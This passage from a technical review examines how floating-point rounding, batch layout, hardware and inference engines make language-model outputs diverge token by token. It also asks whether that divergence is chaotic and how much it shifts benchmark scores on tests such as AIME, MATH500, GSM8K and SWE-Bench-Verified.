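| Chance of a flip per token | Identical after 100 tokens | Identical after 1,000 tokens | Median first divergence |
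|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (worked example) | 95% | 61% | Token 1,386 |
| 0.3% | 74% | 5% | Token 231 |
| 1.3% | 27% | Almost none | Token 53 |

The example's flip rate differs from the measured rates mostly because the example assumes too little noise. Its value for g(0) is realistic for some models, since the shares of small gaps that Chu and colleagues report imply a g(0) of about 0.05 to 0.13. To produce the measured flip rates, the noise E|D| would have to be roughly 0.1 to 0.2, about one BF16 step for a logit between 16 and 32. The example's value of 0.02 is closer to the noise in FP16.

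### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that gaps vary continuously, but BF16 logits can only take widely spaced values, so some gaps are exactly zero. Felicio found such ties at 0.15% to 6.2% of greedy steps, depending on the model and text. In a tie, the software's tie-breaking rule chooses the token, and the smallest numerical change can alter that choice. Felicio therefore tested the formula with the last calculation in FP32.

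An explanation based on the top-two gap also covers only two tokens. For four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, the token chosen in the other run was one of the top two in 94% to 99% of flips and always one of the top three. For the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was in the top two in only 70% of flips and outside the top 50 in about 10%. A small top-two gap does not easily explain those cases.

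The assumption of a constant rate is weaker still. Du and colleagues recorded when 100 TinyLlama answers to mathematics problems first diverged between BF16 and FP16. Fourteen diverged within the first 11 tokens, 33 within 51, 48 within 101 and 59 by the 256-token limit. If the early rate had continued, about 3 answers would have remained identical, instead of 41. Some answers ended before the limit, which explains part of the difference, but some prompts probably also lead to fewer close decisions than others.

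This variation makes long identical answers more common than they would be if every answer had the average flip rate. Suppose half of all answers have a flip rate of 0.0001 per token and the other half 0.0009. The average is 0.0005, but about 18% of 10,000-token answers would stay identical, compared with 0.7% if every answer had that average rate.

Rounding noise is also not random in the way the calculation implies. An unchanged batch layout gives the same noise every time, and even a changed one may cause no flips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the logit gap differed at about 54% of steps for 256-token texts, but at no steps for 512-token texts at any of the three batch sizes they tried. A flip rate therefore applies to a particular set-up, and a researcher who tested only the 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batching had no effect.

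### Why long reasoning answers are more exposed

Every additional token is another chance for a flip. At the illustrative rate of 0.0005 per token, about 36% of answers would stay identical through 2,048 tokens, the cap Yuan and colleagues set for ordinary models. Only about one in 13 million would stay identical through 32,768 tokens, their cap for reasoning models.

Reasoning models may also choose between tokens with close scores more often. Chu and colleagues found a logit gap below 1 at 12.6% of steps for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, compared with about 5% for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-14B. Du and colleagues found that the share of identical answers was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for reasoning models than for ordinary models of the same size.

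Length is probably the larger factor. The reasoning model that Chu and colleagues tested had flip rates of 1.0% to 1.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, had rates of 0.7% to 1.3%. A reasoning model's answer can easily be ten times as long as an ordinary model's.

### Why one flip changes everything after it

Before the first flip, the two runs process the same text and differ only by rounding. Chu and colleagues tracked this difference in the keys and values that the model stores for each token. The difference stayed roughly level from token to token, with no measurable upward trend. At the first flip, the difference in the last layer's keys jumped to 12–60 times its earlier level, depending on the model.

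*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar split when it compared BF16 runs with different batch sizes. By the twentieth generated token, 74% of the comparisons still showed only small differences in the model's internal numbers, 24% showed differences about as large as the numbers themselves, and only 1.5% were in between.

The texts diverge because the chosen token becomes part of the context. Once the answers in the Feynman experiment had split between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", the model was continuing two different texts, and even exact arithmetic would have given them different logits. The two versions can still make the same points, but later tokens no longer have to match. Du and colleagues found that 24 of the 59 diverging pairs of TinyLlama answers differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

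For AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, nearly all of a run can come after the first divergence. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0. The runs produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens and then diverged. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first divergence came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Across the agents tested, the first divergence always came within the first 1% of the run.

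## Does text generation have a prediction horizon like that of a chaotic system?

Two runs of a language model can agree for a hundred tokens and then diverge, much as Lorenz's two weather printouts did. Several researchers have concluded that language models are chaotic. If they are chaotic in the strict sense, a rounding difference grows exponentially from token to token, and each additional bit of precision delays the divergence by only a fixed number of tokens. However, a text generator chooses a token at every step, which removes most of the small difference that a chaotic system would amplify.

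### The case for chaos

Jaca and colleagues make the fullest case. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding. Before each run, they added random numbers to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, without changing any words. The added numbers had a total size between 0.00025 and 0.0005. They then compared the model's hidden states in pairs of runs, token by token.

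About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs chose the same tokens. The difference between them was latent, existing only in the hidden states, where it sometimes shrank. Later the runs chose different tokens, and the distance between their hidden states jumped and then levelled off.

Jaca and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions in a system whose states stay within bounds, which is how chaotic systems behave. They also looked for the stretching and folding that produce chaos in simpler systems. They calculated the largest factor by which each part of a layer can stretch a small difference, and it was above 1 for both attention and the feed-forward block in every layer. Normalisation counteracts this stretching by removing the part of a difference that points in the same direction as the state itself and dividing the rest by the state's size.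 Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, carry the difference on to the next layer.

A small difference passing through the model's layers grew quickly in the first few, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Its size was proportional to the original disturbance, except that for very small disturbances it stayed at about 0.0005, the spacing of FP16 numbers between 0.5 and 1, because rounding alone produced that much.

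Attention is the only part of the model that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. To test its role, Jaca and colleagues limited how far back it could reach:

| Reach of attention | When the two runs chose different tokens |
|---|---|
| The current token only | Never |
| A few tokens | Almost at once |
| An intermediate number | Never |
| Far enough to include the prompt throughout | After a delay |

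With a window of intermediate length, the two runs generated enough identical tokens to fill the window before they could diverge. The window then no longer included the disturbed prompt. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the difference forward.

The test is also evidence against chaotic growth. In a chaotic system, a difference keeps growing after its cause has gone, because it is already part of the state. Here the runs never diverged after the disturbed prompt had left the window, even though the model had computed the tokens still in the window from slightly different numbers.

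In the experiments by Jaca and colleagues, the distance between runs grew in jumps, so exponential curves fitted it poorly. They state that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of an overall Lyapunov exponent, and they use the time of first divergence instead, as a counterpart to the Lyapunov time. But any two runs that eventually differ have a first divergence, whether or not the difference grew exponentially beforehand, so this measure cannot identify chaos by itself. They also followed complete texts in only one model, although they repeated the layer measurements on a second, Phi-4-mini-instruct.

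*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) estimates exponents directly, but across the network's layers rather than from one generated token to the next. Its quasi-Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of a small difference over a limited number of layers. In a 40-layer model, early layers mostly shrank a disturbance and late layers enlarged it. Jaca and colleagues found roughly the reverse, though the two groups disturbed their models in different ways. Li and colleagues also define an exponent over generated tokens, but note that choosing tokens makes infinitely small changes hard to analyse.

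To provide further evidence of chaos, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the numbers in each layer to zero, which cut accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. This shows that the model is fragile, but it is weak evidence about how a tiny difference grows, because the disturbance was far larger than rounding error and occurred in every layer.

A milder claim is that good models work at the edge of chaos, where differences neither grow nor shrink much. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied models that apply one attention layer repeatedly, mostly to solve Sudoku puzzles. The accurate models had a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.1 per pass, slightly above zero. At that rate, a difference grows about fivefold over the 16 passes used in training. These models lacked the feed-forward blocks and position information of ordinary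 language models, and the exponent measures growth per pass through the layer, not per generated token.

### The case for a random waiting time

Suppose the top two logits are 21.3 and 18.1 in one run, and 21.2 and 18.2 in another. Both runs select the same token and use exactly the same embedding for it at the next step, so the difference in the logits has no further effect.

Some difference does remain in the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens. Chu and colleagues found that this difference stayed roughly level from token to token until the first flip, whereas in a chaotic system it would keep growing.

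If so, rounding noise is about as large at token 1,000 as at token 10. The runs diverge at the first step where the top two logits are close enough for the noise to swap their order. The number of tokens before that happens is then random, like the number of die rolls it takes to get a six.

*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) provides direct evidence from speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass. Checking tokens together produces slightly different FP16 logits from generating them one at a time. Even so, 94.0% of 2,700 answers, each 100 tokens long, exactly matched ordinary greedy decoding. The other 161 diverged at only 47 distinct points, because a given prompt diverged at the same position and to the same token whichever drafting method was used.

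At those 47 points, the median logit gap was 0 and the largest was 0.023. Over all generated tokens, the median was 3.0, and only 1.1% of positions had a gap of 0.023 or less. The timing of the divergences also fits a wait for such a small gap better than it fits a steadily growing difference. A difference that grew throughout the text should cause most divergences in the second half, but the median first divergence was at token 38.

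### What an extra bit of precision gains

The two explanations make different predictions about precision. In a chaotic system, halving the initial error adds ln 2/λ steps to the horizon, however long it already is. For a waiting time, let h be the chance of a flip at each token. The median first divergence then comes after about

n = ln 2 / h

tokens. Since h is proportional to the noise when the noise is small, halving the noise doubles n.

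To see how much this matters, suppose that runs in BF16 typically stay together for 100 tokens, and that the noise shrinks as much as the rounding unit does:

| Format | Significant bits | Tokens before divergence, if chaotic | Tokens before divergence, if a waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| FP16 | 11 | 138 | 800 |
| FP32 | 24 | 300 | 6.6 million |

With a waiting time, one more bit of precision allows a text to be twice as long and equally reliable, whereas following a path in a chaotic system for twice as long takes about twice as many bits. This is why Liao and Wang needed thousands of digits to solve the Lorenz equations up to time 10,000.

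Results on the MATH500 benchmark allow a rough test. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in 12 runtime configurations with greedy decoding. The answers diverged on over 90% of problems in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32.

Chaotic growth cannot easily explain this. FP32 has three times as many significant bits as BF16, so if growth were chaotic, the runs should take about three times as long to diverge. The BF16 answers often diverged early, so even if those times tripled, many long reasoning answers would still diverge before they ended. Yet in FP32, 97.8% of the problems had no divergence. The remaining FP32 divergences usually came later in the text, but both explanations predict that.

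For a waiting time, the share of answers of n tokens that diverge is

1 − exp(−hn).

A share of 90% gives hn = 2.3, and a share of 2.2% gives hn = 0.022. The flip rate therefore fell at least 100-fold between BF16 and FP32. The rounding unit fell 65,536-fold, so the result does not confirm that the flip rate is exactly proportional to the rounding unit.

Part of the gap comes from saturation, because once nearly every BF16 answer diverges, a higher flip rate can hardly raise the share of answers that diverge. Even if 499 of the 500 problems had diverged, the calculation would give a drop of only about 280-fold. Chu and colleagues measured a flip rate of about 1% per token for the same model in BF16. At that rate, hn = 30 for a 3,000-token answer, and the drop would be about 1,300-fold.

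Switching from BF16 to FP32 also reduces the noise by less than it reduces the rounding unit, because BF16 runs already do much of their addition in FP32. In the small model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, noise in the logit gap was about 7,000 times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. A reduction of that size would leave about 2 of the 500 problems with diverging answers, whereas 2.2% implies 11. These figures are not far apart, given that comparing 12 configurations gives more chances to diverge than comparing two and that some answers are much longer than 3,000 tokens. Any operations that the GPU software ran in the coarser TF32 format would also leave extra noise.

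Exact ties between BF16 logits also complicate the comparison. Felicio found that these ties caused most of the flips when the noise was smallest, so flips in BF16 do not fall in strict proportion to the noise. The MATH500 figures are much stronger evidence against a gain of a few hundred tokens than for the proportional rule.

### A language model that does not choose tokens

If choosing tokens prevents chaos, a model that skips this step might become chaotic. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) tested this with a soft-token loop, which feeds the model the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. In the textbook example, the next input would be 44% "all", 33% "the", 15% "your" and so on. A small shift in the probabilities changes this input slightly, whereas under greedy decoding it would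 either leave the chosen token unchanged or replace it with a different one.

If eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ(x) is its probability when the model reads x after a fixed prompt, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ(xₜ) eᵢ.

The loop keeps only the latest soft token, so for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, the state is a list of 896 numbers. The same rule updates this state at every step. This makes the loop a dynamical system in the same sense as the map 4x(1 − x), and its Lyapunov exponent has the usual meaning.

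Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The loop settled into repetition at some settings, such as "is it is it", and kept wandering at others. Jones called a setting chaotic if its largest exponent was above 0.001 and the loop showed no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. By this test, 30% of the 262,144 settings in the most detailed scan were chaotic, though about a quarter of a sample of these stopped being chaotic within 100,000 steps. Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

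The mathematics of the loop shows why choosing tokens matters. The factor by which one step stretches a small difference depends on the network itself, on 1/T, and on how widely the probability is spread over different tokens. With two competing tokens, the last two parts contribute a factor proportional to

p(1 − p) / T.

For a logit gap of 1, this factor is 0.197 at T = 1 and 0.00045 at T = 0.1. At low temperatures one token takes nearly all the probability, so the loop suppresses small differences, except at an exact tie, where the factor is 0.25/T and grows as the temperature falls. As T approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a one-token memory, in which small differences matter only near a tie. Very high temperatures also suppress differences, because 1/T is small. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

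### The batch test

Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice from the same start in FP64, changing only the batch layout. Two runs counted as separated if their states came to differ by more than 1%. Almost all the chaotic loops separated, while 182 of the 192 periodic ones stayed together for all 1,500 steps. Smaller tests on larger models gave the same result:

| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Periodic loops that separated |
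|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the smallest model, the timing also matched chaos theory. The chaotic loops separated close to the step predicted from their Lyapunov exponents, and the median ratio of actual to predicted steps was 0.91. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed, so that the kernels added numbers in the same order, every pair of runs was bitwise identical. This confirms that rounding differences between the two batches started the separation.

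In a further control, Jones added small differences by hand, and these also grew at about the predicted rate in chaotic loops. When the added difference was 10⁻⁹ or larger, more than 10% of the periodic loops separated too, which broke a limit Jones had set in advance. This is probably because the same settings can support more than one repeating pattern, and a small difference can move the loop from one to another.

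In BF16, almost all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. The horizon formula explains why BF16 leaves so little time. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, which is typical of the chaotic settings in one of the scans, an initial error of one rounding unit reaches 1% after:

| Format | Steps |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 107 |
| FP32 | 40 |
| BF16 | 3 |

A BF16 rounding error of 0.4% is already close to the 1% threshold, and one forward pass contains many such errors. Even in a loop that shrinks differences, new differences of this size arise at every step, so batch tests in BF16 cannot distinguish chaotic loops from periodic ones.

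A change in the state did not always change the text. Jones compared the most probable tokens over the last 500 steps and found differences in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. In a separate experiment, one chaotic loop repeated the same seven most probable tokens for 2,000 steps, although the underlying probabilities never repeated. The loop would have seemed periodic from the text alone.

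These results establish a logarithmic prediction horizon for soft-token loops, but Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic in this sense. The main experiments used a fixed prompt and one soft token of memory. More memory made chaos more common. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested when it read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens, compared with one in three when it read only the latest.

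### Do the differences reach the answers?

Soft tokens are also used in practice. A reasoning method called Soft Thinking feeds them back while the model works on a problem, then has it write an ordinary answer. Jones ran 256 GSM8K problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8, and counted how many final answers changed:

| Model | Soft Thinking | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 2.3% (greedy) |
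| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% (sampled) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% (sampled) |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% (sampled) |

In the first row, answers are far less stable with soft tokens, but most of the instability seems to come from using a procedure that works badly for this model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 89% of the problems with ordinary greedy reasoning and only 22% to 30% with Soft Thinking. When Jones kept the Soft Thinking procedure but fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers still changed, which is not clearly different from the 21% with soft tokens.

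The last three rows are for reasoning models, which solved 74% to 90% of the problems. Token limits explain nearly all the changes in their answers. The models had at most 1,536 steps to think and 256 tokens to answer. Of the 161 Soft Thinking answers that changed, 158 were on problems where at least one of the two runs reached a limit. The same was true of all 132 answers that changed with sampled tokens. When neither run reached a limit, 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of 477 sampled answers did.

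A harmless difference in wording can lead to a different answer if the thinking limit cuts off one run before it reaches the result and the other just after. When Jones raised the limit to 4,096 steps and reran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 128 problems, 8.6% of the Soft Thinking answers and 17.2% of the sampled answers still changed. Jones also changed the stopping rule and the type of H100 GPU, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of the limit. These tests also do not show how often answers change when every run finishes its reasoning.

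A smaller experiment shows more directly that feedback can carry rounding differences into answers. Jones gave two models 128 additions of two-digit numbers, each alone and in a batch, using a short version of Soft Thinking in BF16. Batching changed 47% of the answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 41% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When Jones replaced the stored context and logits with those of a reference run before every soft step, so that no difference could carry over to the next, the shares fell to 0.8% and zero. At a higher temperature, the two models solved 90 and all 96 of the problems in an earlier set of 96 additions, and batching changed none of their answers. Feedback therefore affected answers mainly where the procedure already worked poorly.

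Two tests of whether chaos impairs reasoning showed no link between chaos in a model's soft-token loop and the accuracy of its ordinary sampled answers. In the first, which used 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which the loop was chaotic, but those prompts also tended to contain harder problems. After Jones adjusted for difficulty, using measures fixed in advance, the difference was +0.15 points (95% interval −1.4 to 1.7). In the second, slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts. Chaos was associated with a change in accuracy of +0.36 points (interval −0.36 to 1.08).

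### Identical text, same answer, same score

Whether ordinary text generation has a prediction horizon depends on what has to stay the same.

Two runs produce identical text up to a horizon, which is the number of tokens before the first flip. This horizon is only partly like that of a chaotic system. In both cases, a difference in the last digits can eventually change everything that follows. But in text generation the difference does not have to grow first, and higher precision multiplies the horizon by a factor, whereas in a chaotic system it adds a fixed amount. The texts also don't always become unrelated after the flip. In the speculative decoding experiment in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the answers that diverged still shared a run of eight tokens with the original after the flip.

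Final answers change less often than the text does, because many different texts can lead to the same answer. In the server-load experiment by Xin and colleagues, only about 4% of the Qwen3-30B-A3B texts that changed ended in a different final answer. The chaos analogy fails for problems that a model solves reliably, because different lines of reasoning reach the same result, whereas chaotic trajectories move apart. The result does depend on the exact path when there is a token limit or when the model can barely solve the problem.

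A benchmark score is an average, so it is more like climate than weather. Changes from right to wrong partly cancel changes from wrong to right. If m answers change, each equally likely to go either way, the number of correct answers typically shifts by about √m. In the test of Soft Thinking on Qwen2.5-7B, Jones found that 6.2% of the 256 problems, or 16, changed in this way, so the typical net shift would be about 4 problems, or 1.6 percentage points. A score has no prediction horizon measured in tokens. Once most texts diverge, its stability depends on how many questions the benchmark has and how often a different text changes whether the answer is correct.

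## How far do scores move when only the machine, the batch or the run changes?

Rounding can change nearly every text that a model writes in BF16 while barely changing its score. It can also move the score by several questions. Yuan and colleagues observed both in one experiment with greedy decoding. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two ordinary ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The five benchmarks were AIME'24 (a mathematics competition with 30 questions), MATH500, and the easy, medium and hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

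Each model took every benchmark in 12 runtime configurations. These covered all combinations of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Yuan and colleagues did all of this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. For the two mathematics tests, the 12 scores had these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
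| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.4 and 2.3 points for every model and difficulty level, and in FP32 it was never above 0.8. Scores usually varied less in FP16 than in BF16. The table has two exceptions, and on the hard LiveCodeBench problems DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.98 points in FP16 and 1.19 in BF16.

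The abstract of the paper describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". Since 9.15 is a standard deviation, the highest and lowest scores were further apart than that. Yuan and colleagues list the individual scores for the A100. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved this many of the 30 AIME questions:

| | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPUs | 14 | 14 | 11 |
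| 4 GPUs | 13 | 16 | 14 |

A researcher with two A100s and a batch size of 32 would have reported 37%, and one with four A100s and a batch size of 16 would have reported 53%. In FP32 the model solved 13 questions in all six configurations.

A standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what we would get if a coin flip decided each of the 30 questions. That seems too high for a model that should solve the easiest questions every time. But an estimate from twelve scores is rough, and the true standard deviation could easily be a quarter lower.

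### Which change matters most

Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy was too noisy for this, so they measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the texts diverged.

The differences were small. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 in BF16, this probability had a standard deviation of 0.0038 with batches of 8 and 0.0034 with batches of 32. The probability varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, but the same model's AIME scores varied about twice as much on the L40S as on the A100. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased variation on the L40S but often reduced it on the A100. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, so there is no general rule about which batch size gives the least variation.

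*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces the variation to software and the layout of tensor-core calculations, not to manufacturing defects in individual chips. It also found that differences between batch sizes began to disappear as texts got longer, and that batch size made no difference when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. In a benchmark with long prompts, batch size may therefore have less effect while the model reads the question, though outputs can still diverge once the model starts writing.

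### Changes in text and length

The texts varied much more than the scores. These are the results on MATH500 for one reasoning model and one ordinary model:

| Model | Format | Problems with differing texts | Average first divergence | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BF16 | 99.6% | Token 65 | 2,774 tokens |
| | FP16 | 86.0% | Token 395 | 2,090 tokens |
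| | FP32 | 5.8% | Token 1,826 | 139 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BF16 | 77.6% | Token 38 | 124 tokens |
| | FP16 | 36.0% | Token 285 | 41 tokens |
| | FP32 | 9.2% | Token 1,510 | 3 tokens |

The 5.8% comes from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 2.2% for the same model and benchmark. The choice makes little difference to the argument about prediction horizons, because the flip rate falls about 90-fold between BF16 and FP32 using the appendix figures for both formats, and at least 100-fold using those in the main text.

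FP32 does not remove every difference, particularly in long answers. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the text of 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's still changed with the configuration.

Some researchers try to make reasoning models write less, so variation in answer length matters too. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same question had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the 12 configurations, compared with about 120 to 210 for the ordinary models. If the questions vary independently, the average length over all 30 questions would still have a standard deviation of roughly 1,700 tokens. A method that appears to shorten answers by an average of 1,000 tokens in one greedy run may therefore not have shortened them at all.

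### Sampling with several runs

With sampling, researchers usually average several runs, which should reduce the effect of any single change. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 on A100s in six configurations (two GPU counts and three batch sizes). In each one they averaged 16 or 64 runs on AIME'24 and 4 runs on MATH500. The averages for the two reasoning models had these standard deviations across configurations, in percentage points:

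| Model | Test | Runs averaged | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 16 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| | AIME'24 | 64 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | MATH500 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME'24 | 16 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| | AIME'24 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| | MATH500 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that low precision adds variance to the intended randomness. The AIME results only partly support this, because with 64 runs the first model varied twice as much in FP32 as in BF16. The researchers attribute that exception to the small number of questions.

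Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for most of the table. If rounding changes no tokens, a fixed seed repeats the same draws and every configuration gives the same average. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32 scored exactly 11.46% in all six configurations with 16 runs. Once rounding changes a token, the rest of the answer is in effect a fresh sample. The averages then differ by sampling noise, which depends on the number of runs and questions and hardly at all on the number format.

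The sampled results also show that a repeatable score may not be typical of the model. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B always scored 43% on AIME'24 with greedy decoding, but averaged about 54% with sampling.

### Other software and larger models

The four models in this experiment have 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. The later server-load experiment by Xin and colleagues included larger models, and few of their final answers changed. Even if all of those answers had changed in the same direction, the GSM8K scores would have moved by only 2.5 points for a 30-billion-parameter model and 1.2 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. If the changes went either way at random, the scores would typically move by less than half a point.

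Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the same contrast between texts and scores when turning prefix caching on and off. The test used greedy decoding and five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions:

| Model | Texts that changed | Average change in accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.1 points | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.9 points | 2.0% | 2.9% |
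| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.0 points | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A third to nearly half of the texts changed, but only 2% to 5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and those switches mostly cancelled out. Llama's 0.9-point gain is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.4 points across the five sets.

Verma also switched Qwen3-8B from the FlashAttention library of attention kernels to FlashInfer. This changed the output text on 55% of 256 questions, compared with under 1% when the same library ran again. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.6%, a gain of six questions. Verma does not treat the gain as evidence that FlashInfer is better, since this was a single comparison.

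Replacing the inference engine, the program that runs the model, can have a much larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines and a reference program on five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding in FP16, processed one question at a time and ran everything on the same type of GPU. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 16.6 points lower on GSM8K with Ollama (61.9%) than with the reference program (78.5%).

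Rounding is unlikely to explain a drop that large. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference program, and there is no obvious reason why rounding would shorten answers so consistently. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to numerical effects and partly to default settings that change the logits. Users can correct these settings. Leaving out Ollama reduces the gap on GSM8K from 16.6 to 4.9 points.

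For each of the two 30-billion-parameter models, the GSM8K scores from all engines were within 0.4 points of each other. On GPQA, which has only 198 questions, the scores varied by 3.5 points for one model and 5.3 for the other. Also on GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference program but lost by 35.4% to 35.9% with LMDeploy. Such reversals were rare in this set of models, most of which had scores that were far apart to begin with.

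Pape and colleagues ran every test with 12 seeds, which should not affect greedy decoding. Outside SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, most engines gave exactly the same score all 12 times. The main exception was vLLM, whose GPQA scores for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.6 points even though it handled one question at a time.

### An earlier finding and later tests

Berk Atil and colleagues reported unstable scores in 2024, before any of these experiments. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), they repeated the same evaluations at temperature 0 and saw accuracy vary by double-digit percentages. Yuan and colleagues also credit them with finding that longer outputs are less consistent.

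Later results support both findings but qualify the first. AIME scores ranged from 37% to 53%, so differences of ten points or more do occur, but on larger tests, changing only the batch or hardware usually moves the score by a point or two.

On some tests, results barely change between runs. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and Wang (2026) repeated part of a standard tool-calling test, in which a model answers with short, structured commands for other software. They ran it at temperature 0 on three models that companies host online, and only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the items ever changed between right and wrong. Such short answers leave few opportunities for a token flip, and a flip need not affect the grade because Chen and colleagues graded the structure of each command. The result does not carry over to tasks in which a model reasons for thousands of tokens.

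### Coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measures how much the scores of coding agents vary on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The three models tested were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2. Each ran with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, at both the temperature its developers suggest and temperature 0. Ten runs in each of these 12 settings gave 60,000 attempts.

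The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setting. Two of the agents gave these results:

| Agent | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 21.4%, 26.4% |
| | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 19.8%, 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 28.8%, 32.4% |
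| | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 18.2%, 21.4% |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any agent. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy with nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures. For some agents the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0, but ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

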